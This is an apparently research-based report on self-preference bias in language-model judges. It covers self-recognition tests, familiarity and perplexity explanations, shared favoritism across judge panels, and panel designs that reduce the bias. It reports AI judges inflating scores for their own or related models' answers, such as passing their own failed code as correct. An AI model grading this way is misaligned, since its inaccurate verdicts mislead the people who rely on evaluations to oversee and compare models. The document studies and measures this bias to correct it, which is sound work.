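$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{yes} \mid \text{own}) + P(\text{no} \mid \text{other})\right]$$

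Balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58% across five models and three sets of programming tasks. A judge that gives the same answer every time gets 50% on this measure. GPT-5 never answered yes in 1,668 trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast answered yes for most programs.

A third format, in *AwarenessBench* (2026), tests separately whether a model can tell two styles apart and whether it knows which style is its own. The model sees a pair of texts by two labeled authors, says which author it is, and matches a new pair of texts to the same two authors. A model can distinguish two styles and still attribute them to the wrong authors. Barkhordar and Thapa asked GPT-5.3-Codex which of two programs Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and it was right only 7.8% of the time. A judge that couldn't distinguish the programs would have been right about half the time. GPT-5.3-Codex kept attributing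 the program with more documentation to Opus, which rarely documents its code.

### What the fine-tuning experiment can show

Panickssery and colleagues also tried to change self-recognition, by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (training them further on a small set of examples) to pick their own summary from a pair. With examples from 500 articles, both models reached over 90% accuracy. Their preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with recognition, and the effect carried over from one collection of articles to the other.

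This is stronger evidence than a comparison of models as released, because the same model changed in both self-recognition and self-preference after a specific kind of training. In a comparison of released models, GPT-4 might score higher on both just because it is a better model in general.

But the experiment doesn't establish that recognition caused the preference. In every training example, the right answer was the model's own summary. The quality question then used the same kind of pair and the same two replies, "1" or "2", so a model could have learned to pick that kind of summary whatever the question was.

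Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These models showed the same relationship between self-recognition and self-preference as the models trained to recognize themselves. The researchers took this as evidence that the trend isn't a side effect of one training task, but a common cause could also explain it. A model that has learned to pick longer summaries may do so both when asked which is better and when asked which is its own, so its self-preference and self-recognition scores would move together without either affecting the other. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence supports the causal claim but doesn't fully validate it, and add that a trait like length is hard to classify. If a model recognizes itself by its wordiness, length is part of how recognition works, so controlling for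 length would remove the effect being tested.

They did rule out one alternative, that fine-tuning had improved the summaries and so made them both easier to recognize and more deserving of preference. Judges slightly preferred the summaries from before fine-tuning, giving the new ones an average score of 0.46, where 0.5 means no preference.

The study had no human ratings of individual summaries, so some of the preference may have been deserved. Roytburg and colleagues used control answers and found no self-preference by the two GPT judges on news summaries.

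### Judges may claim what they like

Pombal and colleagues looked for the same link without fine-tuning. They asked each of nine open-weight judges whether it had written each answer. They then computed the overcredit ratio separately for the judge's own answers that it labeled as its own and those it didn't.

| Benchmark | Ratio for answers the judge claimed (95% interval) | Ratio for answers it did not claim (95% interval) |
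|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 (1.75 to 2.02) | 0.72 (0.67 to 0.78) |
| HealthBench | 1.01 (0.99 to 1.03) | 0.78 (0.67 to 0.94) |
| IFEval | 1.16 (1.06 to 1.29) | 1.09 (0.99 to 1.21) |

On LiveCodeBench, when a judge claimed one of its own programs, it marked failed tests as passed almost twice as often as it did for unrelated models. When it didn't claim its own program, it was stricter than usual. On IFEval, the intervals for claimed and unclaimed answers overlap. On HealthBench, judges were harsher on answers they didn't claim but showed no clear favoritism toward the ones they did. GPT-5, which had by far the highest ratio on LiveCodeBench, is not among the nine judges.

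Judges may grade programs more leniently because they recognize them as their own, but a judge could also claim a program as its own because it rates the program highly. Suppose a judge ignores authorship when grading. It passes 60% of the failed programs that look good to it and 20% of the rest, and it claims every program that looks good. If half of every model's failed programs look good to it, it passes 40% of each model's failed programs, including its own. Dividing the pass rates for its own failed programs by that 40% gives a ratio of 1.5 for those it claims and 0.5 for those it doesn't, even though the judge has no favoritism.

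Pombal and colleagues mention splitting only the judge's own answers in this test. Comparing the judge's own claimed answers with other models' answers that it also claimed would rule out the problem. In the example, both rates would be 60%, for a ratio of 1.

There is a fair amount of evidence that judges identify answers they like as their own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a 2024 study by Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition, because models picked whichever answer seemed best to them. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to name the author of a text from a list of those ten. Accuracy was about 10%, the same as chance. For texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. In their reasoning, the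 models often linked these two families with high-quality writing.

In code, judges seem to use length and documentation to identify their own programs. When Barkhordar and Thapa showed judges pairs of programs, Claude Haiku identified its own 83.9% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 but only 31.5% of the time against GPT-5. Haiku's programs were usually longer than DeepSeek's and shorter than GPT-5's. DeepSeek wrote the shortest programs of the four models with a full set of opponents, and it picked its own only about 30% of the time against any of them. Across all 14 pairings of judge and opponent, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the judge's own program was longer.

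Length could also help explain Pombal and colleagues' split on LiveCodeBench. When they grouped each judge's programs by length, the overcredit ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter and 5.32 for the longest. They suggest that longer programs are harder to evaluate. If judges also tend to claim their longer programs as their own, the claimed ones will have a higher ratio whether or not recognition has any effect.

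Barkhordar and Thapa then removed the surface cues with a program that deleted comments, documentation and type annotations and gave local variables neutral names. This didn't change how many tests the code passed. GPT-5's accuracy at picking its own code over Grok's fell from 81.9% to 45.2%. A simple classifier trained to tell the two models' code apart was still right 93.9% of the time, so the code contained signs of its author that GPT-5 didn't use.

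The same cleanup removed the only clear self-preference in the study. On the original code, Claude Haiku chose its own program over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, 11.8 points more often than Gemini, an outside judge, chose Haiku's program. On the cleaned code, the difference was −1.1 points. Haiku seems to prefer documented code in general, since it also chose the documented program 76% of the time when neither program was its own. A judge like this favors its own code because that code is documented, and it would favor a competitor's documented code just as much.

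### Newer models recognize the family but not the model

Most of these negative results come from small, fast or older models. The strongest current models are much better at identifying who wrote ordinary prose. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked five models to name each text's author without a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, Claude Opus 5.5 for 97.8% and Gemini 4 Argon for 97.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 58.8%, which overstates its ability because it tended to answer OpenAI or Anthropic by default.

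They rarely identified the exact model. For texts by models released in 2026, Fable 5.2 named the right model in 1 of 1,792 cases. A judge that identifies the developer well but the model poorly could easily mistake a sibling's answer for its own. Recognition could then cause same-family preference as well as self-preference, and the recognition explanation would no longer predict that a judge treats its siblings like models from other families.

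It also weakens the assumption that recognition affects only one judge on the panel. If Claude and Gemini judges can both tell that an unlabeled answer came from a Claude model, Claude's reputation may influence both of them, just as a visible label would. Recognition can also be systematically wrong. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two models from other developers, to Claude. A Claude judge that favored writing it attributed to its own family would raise those models' scores too. Because those models count as unrelated candidates, the measured favoritism toward Claude would be too low.

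Judges might not use this ability when grading. Desai and colleagues asked the models directly who wrote the text and had them list their evidence, but a judge asked about quality may never consider the author.

### Perplexity and the familiarity explanation

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given everything before it. Perplexity summarizes these probabilities for a text of N tokens:

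$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose an answer has four tokens, and Alder Large gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.625 and 0.25. Their product is 0.0625, or 1/16, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 16, which is 2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. If Birch's judge gives each token a probability of 0.25, its perplexity for the same answer is 4. Perplexity therefore depends on both the model and the text, which makes it a natural candidate for explaining why one judge scores an answer higher than the others do.

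Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges prefer their own answers because they favor familiar text. Using conversations and human votes from Chatbot Arena, they found that GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of human votes for its own answer, but only 42.5% of votes for the other answer.

They calculated each answer's perplexity under six open judge models and grouped the pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity. Four of the six judges favored the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the more predictable one, more strongly than people did. They then separated out the pairs that included the judge's own answer. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models' answers. This is what we would expect if the judges favored predictable answers regardless of which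 model wrote them.

The test left out GPT-4, which had the strongest bias of the eight judges, because OpenAI's service didn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate its perplexity. Several of the six remaining judges had almost no self-preference to begin with, so finding none at equal perplexity is weak evidence about its cause. Newer Llama models also favored predictable answers more than people did, but Wataoka and colleagues couldn't make the second comparison for them because the conversations included none of these models' answers.

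### How much likelihood explains in the four-family panel

Awuni and colleagues extended the idea from a judge's own answers to those of its family. They ran each answer through the judge and averaged the natural logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens. The average was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others. These correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4, so the family's answers were about twice as predictable to the judge.

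They then added this measure to a regression that included their earlier controls. The coefficient for sharing a family fell by 61%, from 0.299 (about 35% higher odds of support) to 0.116 (about 12% higher odds). The remaining effect was still statistically significant (p = 0.006).

It is tempting to conclude that familiarity causes 61% of same-family preference, but Awuni and colleagues warn against this for two reasons.

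One problem is that, in a regression on odds, adding a variable can change the family coefficient even if that variable is unrelated to family. Suppose that sharing a family triples the odds of support on every question. Support rises from 25% to 50% on hard questions and from 50% to 75% on easy ones. If half the questions are hard, overall support rises from 37.5% to 62.5%, which multiplies the odds by only 2.78. Adding question difficulty to the regression would raise that estimate to 3. A change in the family coefficient therefore does not necessarily show how much of the family effect the added variable explains. With coefficients as small as these, the distortion is probably slight.

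The bigger problem is that something else could make an answer both predictable and appealing to the judge. Suppose the Alder models were trained on answers that begin with a direct conclusion. Alder Large will predict such openings easily, and it may also have learned to score directness highly. Adding predictability to the regression would then shrink the family coefficient even if predictability did not affect the verdict. In that case, making the wording less predictable while keeping the direct opening would not change the judge's score.

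The analysis could also err in the other direction, by removing too little of familiarity's effect. Awuni and colleagues measured only the first 400 characters of each answer, which may not represent the rest. With such a rough measure, some of the remaining 12% could also be due to familiarity.

### Comparing answers that are equally predictable

Pombal and colleagues instead compared answers with similar perplexity. For each of the nine open-weight judges, they sorted the answers of all twelve candidates into four equal groups, from most to least predictable. If familiarity explained self-preference, the overcredit ratio within each group should be about 1.

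In the most predictable group, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 on HealthBench (1.01 to 1.06) and 0.94 on IFEval (0.89 to 1.03). So some self-preference remained on two of the three benchmarks, though it was tiny on HealthBench. The estimates for the less predictable groups are almost useless because few of a judge's own answers fell into them. In the third group on LiveCodeBench, for example, the ratio was 17.63 (0 to 44).

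The most predictable quarter of answers is also a wide group, so a judge's own answers within it are probably still more predictable than the others. That remaining difference could produce a ratio above 1. It is unclear how much the matching changed the ratio, because the nine judges' published ratios on LiveCodeBench average about 1.8 without matching, which is well inside the interval for the matched figure. The result is evidence against the claim that familiarity explains the whole effect, but it doesn't show whether familiarity explains most of it or very little.

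The kind of task may explain some of the disagreement with Awuni and colleagues. Their judges chose between answers to open-ended requests, where a preference for familiar phrasing can easily affect the verdict. When a judge decides whether a program passes a specific test, such preferences matter less and genuine mistakes about its own code matter more.

### When recognition works through predictability

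The two explanations may overlap. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) proposes that a model decides whether it wrote a text by implicitly weighing how likely it would have been to produce it. In a small test with about 30 one-sentence summaries per condition, a model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own summaries. That probability fell sharply when the same model had written the summaries at a very high temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random, so the text no longer resembled what the model would usually write.

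However, predictability alone wasn't enough to make the model judge that it had written a text. It gave a near-zero probability of having written famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, which it could presumably predict almost word for word. Self-recognition can therefore be separated from familiarity in principle, at least for some texts.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

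Awuni and colleagues call for an experiment that changes how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same. To test recognition as well, it should include equally predictable answers by the judge and by another model. With Alder Large as the judge, it could run as follows:

1. Have Alder Large and Birch each write many answers to the same questions, some at a higher temperature to get less predictable wording. Keep only answers that reach the same correct conclusion and that people, without knowing the author, rate as equally good.
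2. Calculate Alder Large's perplexity for each answer. For every question, pick one predictable and one less predictable answer by each author, with matching levels, such as perplexities of 2.5 and 3.5.
3. Have Alder Large score the four answers without names, each in a separate conversation.
4. In further conversations, ask whether it wrote each answer.

Requiring the same conclusion keeps Alder Large from favoring an answer just because it agrees with it. The possible causes then predict different scores:

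| What the judge responds to | Its own answer compared with Birch's at equal perplexity | Predictable compared with less predictable answers by one author |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability alone | Same score | Predictable answer scores higher |
| Recognition through other cues, such as formatting | Its own scores higher | Same score |
| Recognition through predictability | Same score | Predictable answer scores higher |

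Scores alone can't distinguish the first and last rows, so the experiment also records whether the judge claims to have written each answer. If, among equally predictable answers, the judge gives higher scores only to those it claims as its own, recognition becomes more plausible. But the judge might claim answers because it favors them. Settling this requires changing which answers the judge identifies as its own without changing their wording.

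Besides using false labels, experimenters can manipulate self-recognition in open-weight models by changing their internal activity. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes earlier work by Ackerman and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity in a Llama 3 model linked to recognizing its own text. Strengthening or weakening that pattern made the model claim or deny having written arbitrary texts. If strengthening it also raised the model's quality scores for the same answers, that would be direct evidence that recognition affects judging. The experimenter would also need to disturb unrelated patterns by the same amount, to rule out the possibility that any such interference raises scores.

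To apply the results to a panel, the experimenter also needs every other judge's perplexity for the same answers. Models divide text into tokens differently, so raw perplexities aren't comparable between judges, but the experimenter can rank the answers from most to least predictable for each judge. Some of Alder's answers will be unusually predictable to Alder Large alone, and others to the whole panel. If predictability drives the scores, replacing Alder Large should remove most of the unearned advantage from the first group and much less from the second.

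## When the other judges share the preference

Replacing Alder Large on a panel removes only the favoritism unique to that judge. If the Birch and Cedar judges also overrate Alder's answers, the panel will still favor them. A crossed design can't detect this shared favoritism, because it measures each judge against the others.

### A bonus that leaves the lift unchanged

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar all deserve a 6, and each judge adds one point for its own family. Now suppose all three judges, including Alder's own, add another 0.8 points to Alder's answers:

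| Judge | Alder's answers | Birch's answers | Cedar's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 7.8 | 6 | 6 |
| Birch | 6.8 | 7 | 6 |
| Cedar | 6.8 | 6 | 7 |

Alder's same-family lift is 7.8 − 6.8, or one point, the same as before the extra bonus. If only the two judges from other families score each candidate, Alder averages 6.8 and its rivals average 6, so Alder keeps the whole 0.8-point advantage.

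Correcting for each judge's generosity doesn't help. If every judge adds s points to one candidate in a grid with m candidates, that candidate's cells and column average rise by s, while the row averages and the overall average rise by s/m. The part specific to the judge and candidate therefore changes by

$$s - \frac{s}{m} - s + \frac{s}{m} = 0$$

If all the judges favor a candidate equally, the bonus is counted as part of the candidate's strength. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, for example, Qwen's answers got average support of 0.544 from the other three judges. If all four judges overrated Qwen by 3 points, its lift would still be 7.6 points, and Qwen would look like a stronger candidate than it is.

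Finding a shared preference takes a standard from outside the panel. With human ratings on the same scale, let S_c be the average score candidate c gets from judges outside its family, and H_c the average human score for the same answers. The shared lean toward c is

$$B_c = (S_c - H_c) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k}(S_k - H_k)$$

Subtracting the average over all m candidates removes general leniency. If people give all three candidates a 6, B is 0.53 for Alder and −0.27 for each rival, which recovers the 0.8-point gap. With an answer key, the experimenter can instead check whether outside judges mark Alder's wrong answers as correct more often than other candidates' wrong answers to the same questions.

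### Five judges compared with human voters

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges reassess 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, each with an existing human vote. The judges were three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Han and Kim calculated how much more support each judge gave each developer's models than the human voters did.

All five judges gave less support than the voters to models from Mistral (by 6.6 to 15.9 percentage points) and Alibaba (by 3.2 to 19.0 points). Neither company had a judge in the study. Without the votes, the judges' shared lean would have been mistaken for weakness in the models' answers. Comparing the judges only with one another would have made Claude Haiku 4.5 seem to favor Alibaba by about 11 points, because its support was 3.2 points below the voters' while the other judges' was 14.2 points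 below on average.

The published figures also allow a rough comparison of panels with and without a family's judge. The table averages the three low-cost judges (Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite), one from each company, and shows by how many percentage points the panel's support for each developer's models exceeds the voters'. Han and Kim do not report these averages.

| Developer of the candidates | All three judges | Without the developer's own judge |
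|---|---|---|
| Google | +5.6 | +0.6 |
| OpenAI | +5.0 | +11.2 |
| Anthropic | +1.0 | +6.8 |
| Mistral | −9.9 | No judge to remove |
| Alibaba | −8.0 | No judge to remove |

Removing the Gemini judge brings Google's support almost into line with the votes. Removing the OpenAI judge, Luna, more than doubles OpenAI's advantage, because the other two judges favor OpenAI's models and Luna doesn't. So the effect of removing a family's judge depends on the remaining judges' preferences, and removal can increase that family's advantage.

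Some of these differences may reflect poor judging. A judge that chose at random would support weak candidates more than voters do and strong candidates less. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, and its ranking barely matched the voters' (a correlation of 0.17, where 1 is perfect). Voters ranked the three Claude models last of nine, so Luna's large apparent preference for Anthropic could be partly noise. This explanation works less well for the Mistral and Alibaba models, because voters ranked them in the middle, where random choices should change support very little.

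The voters could also be wrong. Arena votes record what users liked, and Han and Kim say that their comparison doesn't show which side is right. Perhaps the judges noticed mistakes in the Mistral and Alibaba answers that users missed. An experimenter would need careful blind ratings or an answer key to call the judges' shared preference favoritism.

Individual votes are an especially unreliable standard. When all three low-cost judges picked a winner, they all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of cases, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. This gap may partly reflect voter error, because competent judges will all disagree with a voter who picks the worse answer. Averaging many votes reduces this problem. Among 23 pairs of models with a clear human preference, the three judges reached the same wrong conclusion about only one.

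Haiku and Flash-Lite each matched the voters on 22 of the 23 pairs, and both got the same pair wrong. Requiring the two judges to agree, a common check when there are no human labels, would not have caught that error.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

More evidence comes from studies of how often judges make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and a judge was wrong if it disagreed with the majority. The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.39. For k judges, the effective panel size, or number of effective votes, is

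$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1+8(0.39)} \approx 2.2$$

As k grows, this approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as its best member (71.8%). On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points.

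A much larger panel did no better by this measure. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges provided only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes on the same kind of task. But when the goal was to reproduce the spread of human answers instead of the majority answer, the same judges were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people.

### Whether mixing families makes errors more independent

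Using different families usually helps more than asking one model repeatedly. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models from different families, each with three prompts, to check facts about products. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Three families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts. But each family had only one model, so 0.53 is the correlation between the same model's errors under different prompts. Errors from two different Qwen models, for example, might correlate less.

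Even across families, the correlation is far from zero. The 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* likewise found that juries of different models were less accurate than independent errors would predict, and concluded that mixing families under a shared prompt doesn't restore independence.

Differences in ability may matter more than differences in developer. Hossain and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge was only 0.07. Small judges from the same family made more similar errors than those from different families on one dataset, but less similar errors on another.

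Adding five small judges to six frontier judges raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. Weak judges make many mistakes that strong judges avoid, which lowers the correlation between judges but doesn't necessarily improve the panel's verdicts.

Li and colleagues found that choosing judges carefully can improve both a panel's diversity and its accuracy. Starting from panels of the five or seven most accurate judges, they swapped at most two members for judges whose errors were less alike. This raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The swaps replaced judges ranked in the top six for accuracy with judges ranked 15th or lower.

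### Shared errors are not necessarily shared favoritism

None of these correlations shows that judges from different families favor the same candidate. In the sentence experiments, the judges weren't grading any model's answers, so there was no candidate to favor. They did share a preference for the label "contradiction". It accounted for 51% of the mistakes on items that all nine judges got wrong, although it was the right label for only 16.5% of items.

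Suppose all the judges on a panel get the same 20 comparisons between Alder and Birch wrong. Their errors are equally correlated whether the mistakes are split evenly between the two candidates or all favor Alder, but Alder moves up the ranking only if they all favor it.

Judges can also share a preference when their errors are almost uncorrelated. Suppose Alder's and Birch's failed answers are equally hard to judge, but every judge wrongly passes 30% of Alder's and 20% of Birch's. The judges otherwise err independently. With equal numbers of failures from each candidate, the correlation between two judges' errors is only about 0.01. A majority vote of three judges passes 21.6% of Alder's failures and 10.4% of Birch's. Voting reduces the number of errors, but Alder's advantage grows slightly, from 10 percentage points to 11.2.

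A high correlation is therefore a reason to test for shared favoritism, but the test is still worth running when the correlation is low. It has to compare answers that are equally hard to judge. Pombal and colleagues' five-family committee was still much more likely to pass GPT-5's failed programs than other models', but the judges from other families may have missed the same subtle bugs. The study's existing verdicts could be used to compare how often the ten judges from other families passed programs by GPT-5 and by another strong model on tests that both models failed. If they passed GPT-5's programs more often, that would be better evidence of a shared preference, although differences between the bugs could still explain it.

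This check wouldn't work on HealthBench, because any preference that most of the reference judges share becomes part of the standard.

### What a reduction in bias can mean

Other research is more favorable to panels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate how positive or how toxic more than 500 sentences were, using various prompts and scales. Averaging three judges that used different models reduced bias by 37.0% for sentiment and 34.6% for toxicity, compared with a single judge. The expected reduction would be about 42% if the judges' biases were independent and all followed the same bell curve centered on zero. Much of this bias therefore seems to be particular to each judge and its setup.

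When the three models used the same prompt and scale, the reductions were smaller, at 27.9% and 18.6%. A prompt can bias all the judges in the same direction. For example, judges who rated toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3 overrated it by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to a 7-point scale.

But "bias" here means the difference between a judge's average score and the average human score over all the sentences, which shows whether the judge is too generous or too strict overall. Grok 4.1 wrote every sentence, so the experiment couldn't measure favoritism toward one candidate over another. A panel that gave Alder half a point too much and Birch half a point too little would have no bias by this definition if both candidates wrote the same number of answers.

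### How different families become related

Two model families can be related even if they share no models, for example when a developer trains a new model in one family on the other family's answers. *Preference Leakage* (2025) calls the new model a student, and found that judges clearly favored students trained on the judges' own output. The bias was stronger for smaller students and on some types of question, and it was hardest to detect on subjective questions.

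A judge's preference for its student can make a test that defines families by developer understate the judge's self-preference. Suppose Birch is a student of Alder Large, which passes 40% of its own failed answers, 30% of Birch's and 20% of Cedar's. If the experimenter counts Birch as unrelated, the comparison rate is the average of Birch's and Cedar's, and Alder Large's overcredit ratio is 40/25, or 1.6. Using only Cedar as the comparison gives 40/20, or 2.

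The finding concerns a judge favoring models that learned from it. The reverse bias could also affect a replacement panel, if a student used as a judge favors its teacher. If Birch learned to prefer Alder's style as well as imitate it, replacing Alder Large with Birch would leave some of the favoritism in place. Small open-weight judges may pose this risk even when their errors correlate only weakly with those of frontier models, because some of them learned from frontier models' answers.

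Judges may also favor models that behave like them, whatever the reason for the resemblance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how similarly nine judges and 39 candidates answered questions, and had the judges grade the candidates' answers. All nine gave higher scores to candidates more similar to them, so leaving the judge's own model out of the ranking is not enough to remove the bias. A test of this kind has to account for accuracy, since two good models will resemble each other just by getting the same questions right. In a crossed design, an experimenter could add the measured similarity between each judge and candidate to the regression, alongside the yes-or-no variable for family.

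Models from different families can also share a preference because they work in a similar way. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) studied models that reorder search results by relevance, using them both as candidates and as judges. Judges that didn't reason before answering favored other families that also didn't, and rated the reasoning family, Rank1, much lower. Human assessors also found Rank1's search results relatively weak, so at least part of its low rating was deserved. Without the human labels, nobody could have known how much of the judges' agreement reflected quality.

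Judges may also share a preference because they reuse the same components. Koyama and colleagues found that some related image-and-text models favored one another's captions, especially in the LLaVA family. They suggest the causes are overlapping training data and reused connectors, the parts that translate an image into a form the language model can process. They did not test this by changing one component at a time, so the explanation remains a guess.

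Models from different companies can also share components. Molmo-7B-D, one of the twelve models in that study, comes from a different developer than Qwen2.5-VL-7B but is built on a Qwen language model. A panel that used one to judge the other would look mixed to organizers who checked only the developers' names.

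## What to change when favoritism survives

If a test finds more favoritism than a benchmark's organizers can tolerate, they can change the judges, the rule that combines the verdicts, or the question they ask the judges. Changing the judges works best when one judge causes the favoritism. None of these changes reliably removes a preference that all the judges share, so the organizers still need to check the scores against human judgments or an answer key.

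### Barring judges from their own family's answers

Suppose answers by Alder, Birch and Cedar all deserve a 6. Alder Large is a strict but impartial judge that gives every answer a 4.5, while two judges from other families give every answer a 6. With all three judges, each candidate averages 5.5. If the organizers bar Alder Large from scoring Alder's answer, Alder's average rises to 6 and its rivals stay at 5.5. Alder then leads only because Alder Large still scores its rivals.

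On a panel of n judges, barring a judge from scoring its own family's answers gives that family an undeserved s/n points if the judge is s points stricter than the others, and takes away s/n points if it is s points more lenient. Favoritism of L points adds L/n to the family's score, so barring the judge without adjusting for strictness does more harm than good when s is larger than L. In *Re-Search*, the Gemma judge scored every model about 1.2 points higher than the other two judges did, while the judges' extra support for their own families was at most 0.33 points. Barring the Gemma judge from scoring Gemma's answers would lower that model's score by about 0.4 points to remove a bonus of at most 0.11.

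The published scores in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* show how far this can distort a ranking. On average, the Gemini judge passed 81.8% of answers, the Claude judge 76.3% and the GPT-4o judge 66.4%. The leaderboard used all three judges for every model. The last two columns below show its top five recalculated without the judge from each model's own family.

| Model | All three judges | Own family's judge barred | Barred, with centered scores |
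|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.6 | 81.4 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82.9 | 80.5 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.0 | 76.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.4 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4o | 78.8 | 81.8 | 77.6 |

Barring alone moves GPT-4o from fifth place to first, because the strictest judge no longer scores it. Centering undoes this by subtracting each judge's average from that judge's scores before combining them. The scores in the table have the overall average added back.

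Each judge's average has to cover the same candidates. Suppose Alder deserves an 8 and its two rivals a 6. A judge barred from scoring Alder would average 6, while an equally strict judge that scored all three would average 6.67, so centering on these averages would treat the first judge as stricter. One solution is to collect the barred verdicts and use them only to calculate the average, as in the table, but any favoritism in them affects the average slightly. A cleaner solution is to fit one strictness value per judge and one strength value per candidate, using only judges' verdicts on other families' candidates. For the FACTS scores, this puts GPT-4o at 77.9 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 77.1, which swaps fourth and fifth place and leaves the top three unchanged.

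Using ranks instead of scores also removes differences in strictness between judges, but a judge barred from ranking its own candidate ranks fewer answers. The average position is 4.5 among eight answers and 4 among seven, so every other candidate would gain. Organizers can avoid this by converting the ranks to pairwise wins and fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each candidate's strength even if some comparisons are missing.

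Centering can't restore the information that a barred judge would have added. In a test against human labels, the GPT-4o judge wrongly passed 32% of the answers that strayed from their source document, compared with 45% for Claude and 56% for Gemini. Barring GPT-4o from judging OpenAI's answers leaves those answers to the two judges that miss more errors. GPT-4o can also still mark down the answers of OpenAI's rivals.

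### Contests between two families that both have judges

When a panel compares answers from two families, excluding only one of those families' judges can create a bias. Suppose judges from Alder, Birch and Cedar compare equally good answers by Alder and Birch. The Alder and Birch judges each give their own family 60% of their support, and the Cedar judge splits its support evenly. The full panel gives Alder 50% of its support, but without Alder's judge this falls to 45%.

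Organizers should therefore bar both judges or neither. Barring both leaves only Cedar's judge, whose preferences then decide every contest between Alder and Birch. With four families on the panel, two judges remain, and they can tie. A panel needs judges from five families to leave three unrelated judges for each contest.

The remaining judges may also have a favorite, like the two in Han and Kim's study that favored OpenAI's models.

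### Judges from families outside the competition

Using judges from families with no candidates, as in *Polistemics*, avoids most of these complications. Every judge scores every candidate, so a judge's strictness affects all candidates equally. The judges may still favor a model trained on their own output or share a preference for one family's style.

The main difficulty is finding enough capable judges. If a leaderboard ranks models from every leading developer, none of them is left to supply judges. On LiveCodeBench, the four GPT and Claude judges that Pombal and colleagues tested were 91% to 97% accurate. If the leaderboard ranks both families, the best of the eight remaining judges is only 79% accurate.

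A weak judge from an outside family can distort results more than a judge that favors its own family. GPT-5 failed 337 of the 5,685 tests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 853, a difference of 9.1 percentage points. Based on how often each judge passes failed tests, and ignoring correct programs that a judge wrongly fails, judging with GPT-5 would give a difference of about 11.0 points, which is closer to the true gap than the 4.5 or so from Gemma 3 27B. But favoritism can put the wrong candidate first, whereas a judge that misses the same share of every candidate's failures only makes the gap smaller.

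Adding judges doesn't always make up for losing the best one. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which tests whether answers stick to retrieved documents, found that o3-mini-high alone sometimes outperformed a majority vote of three models. One of the three, Gemini 2.0 Flash, ranked its own answers second, while both other judges ranked them first, so barring a judge like that would do little to reduce favoritism.

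Human annotators are the other option for outside judges. Yang and colleagues estimate that having three annotators rate each of 2,000 answers would cost $5,000 to $7,500, compared with $78 for two model judges. Using annotators only for candidates whose scores are close may be more affordable.

### One seat for every competing family

Giving each family one judge cancels favoritism only if the judges are about equally partial. The lifts that Awuni and colleagues measured ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. If each judge favors only its own family, and takes that support equally from the other three, the bias left in the four-judge average is

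$$\text{remaining bias}_f = \frac{3}{8}\left(L_f - \bar{L}\right)$$

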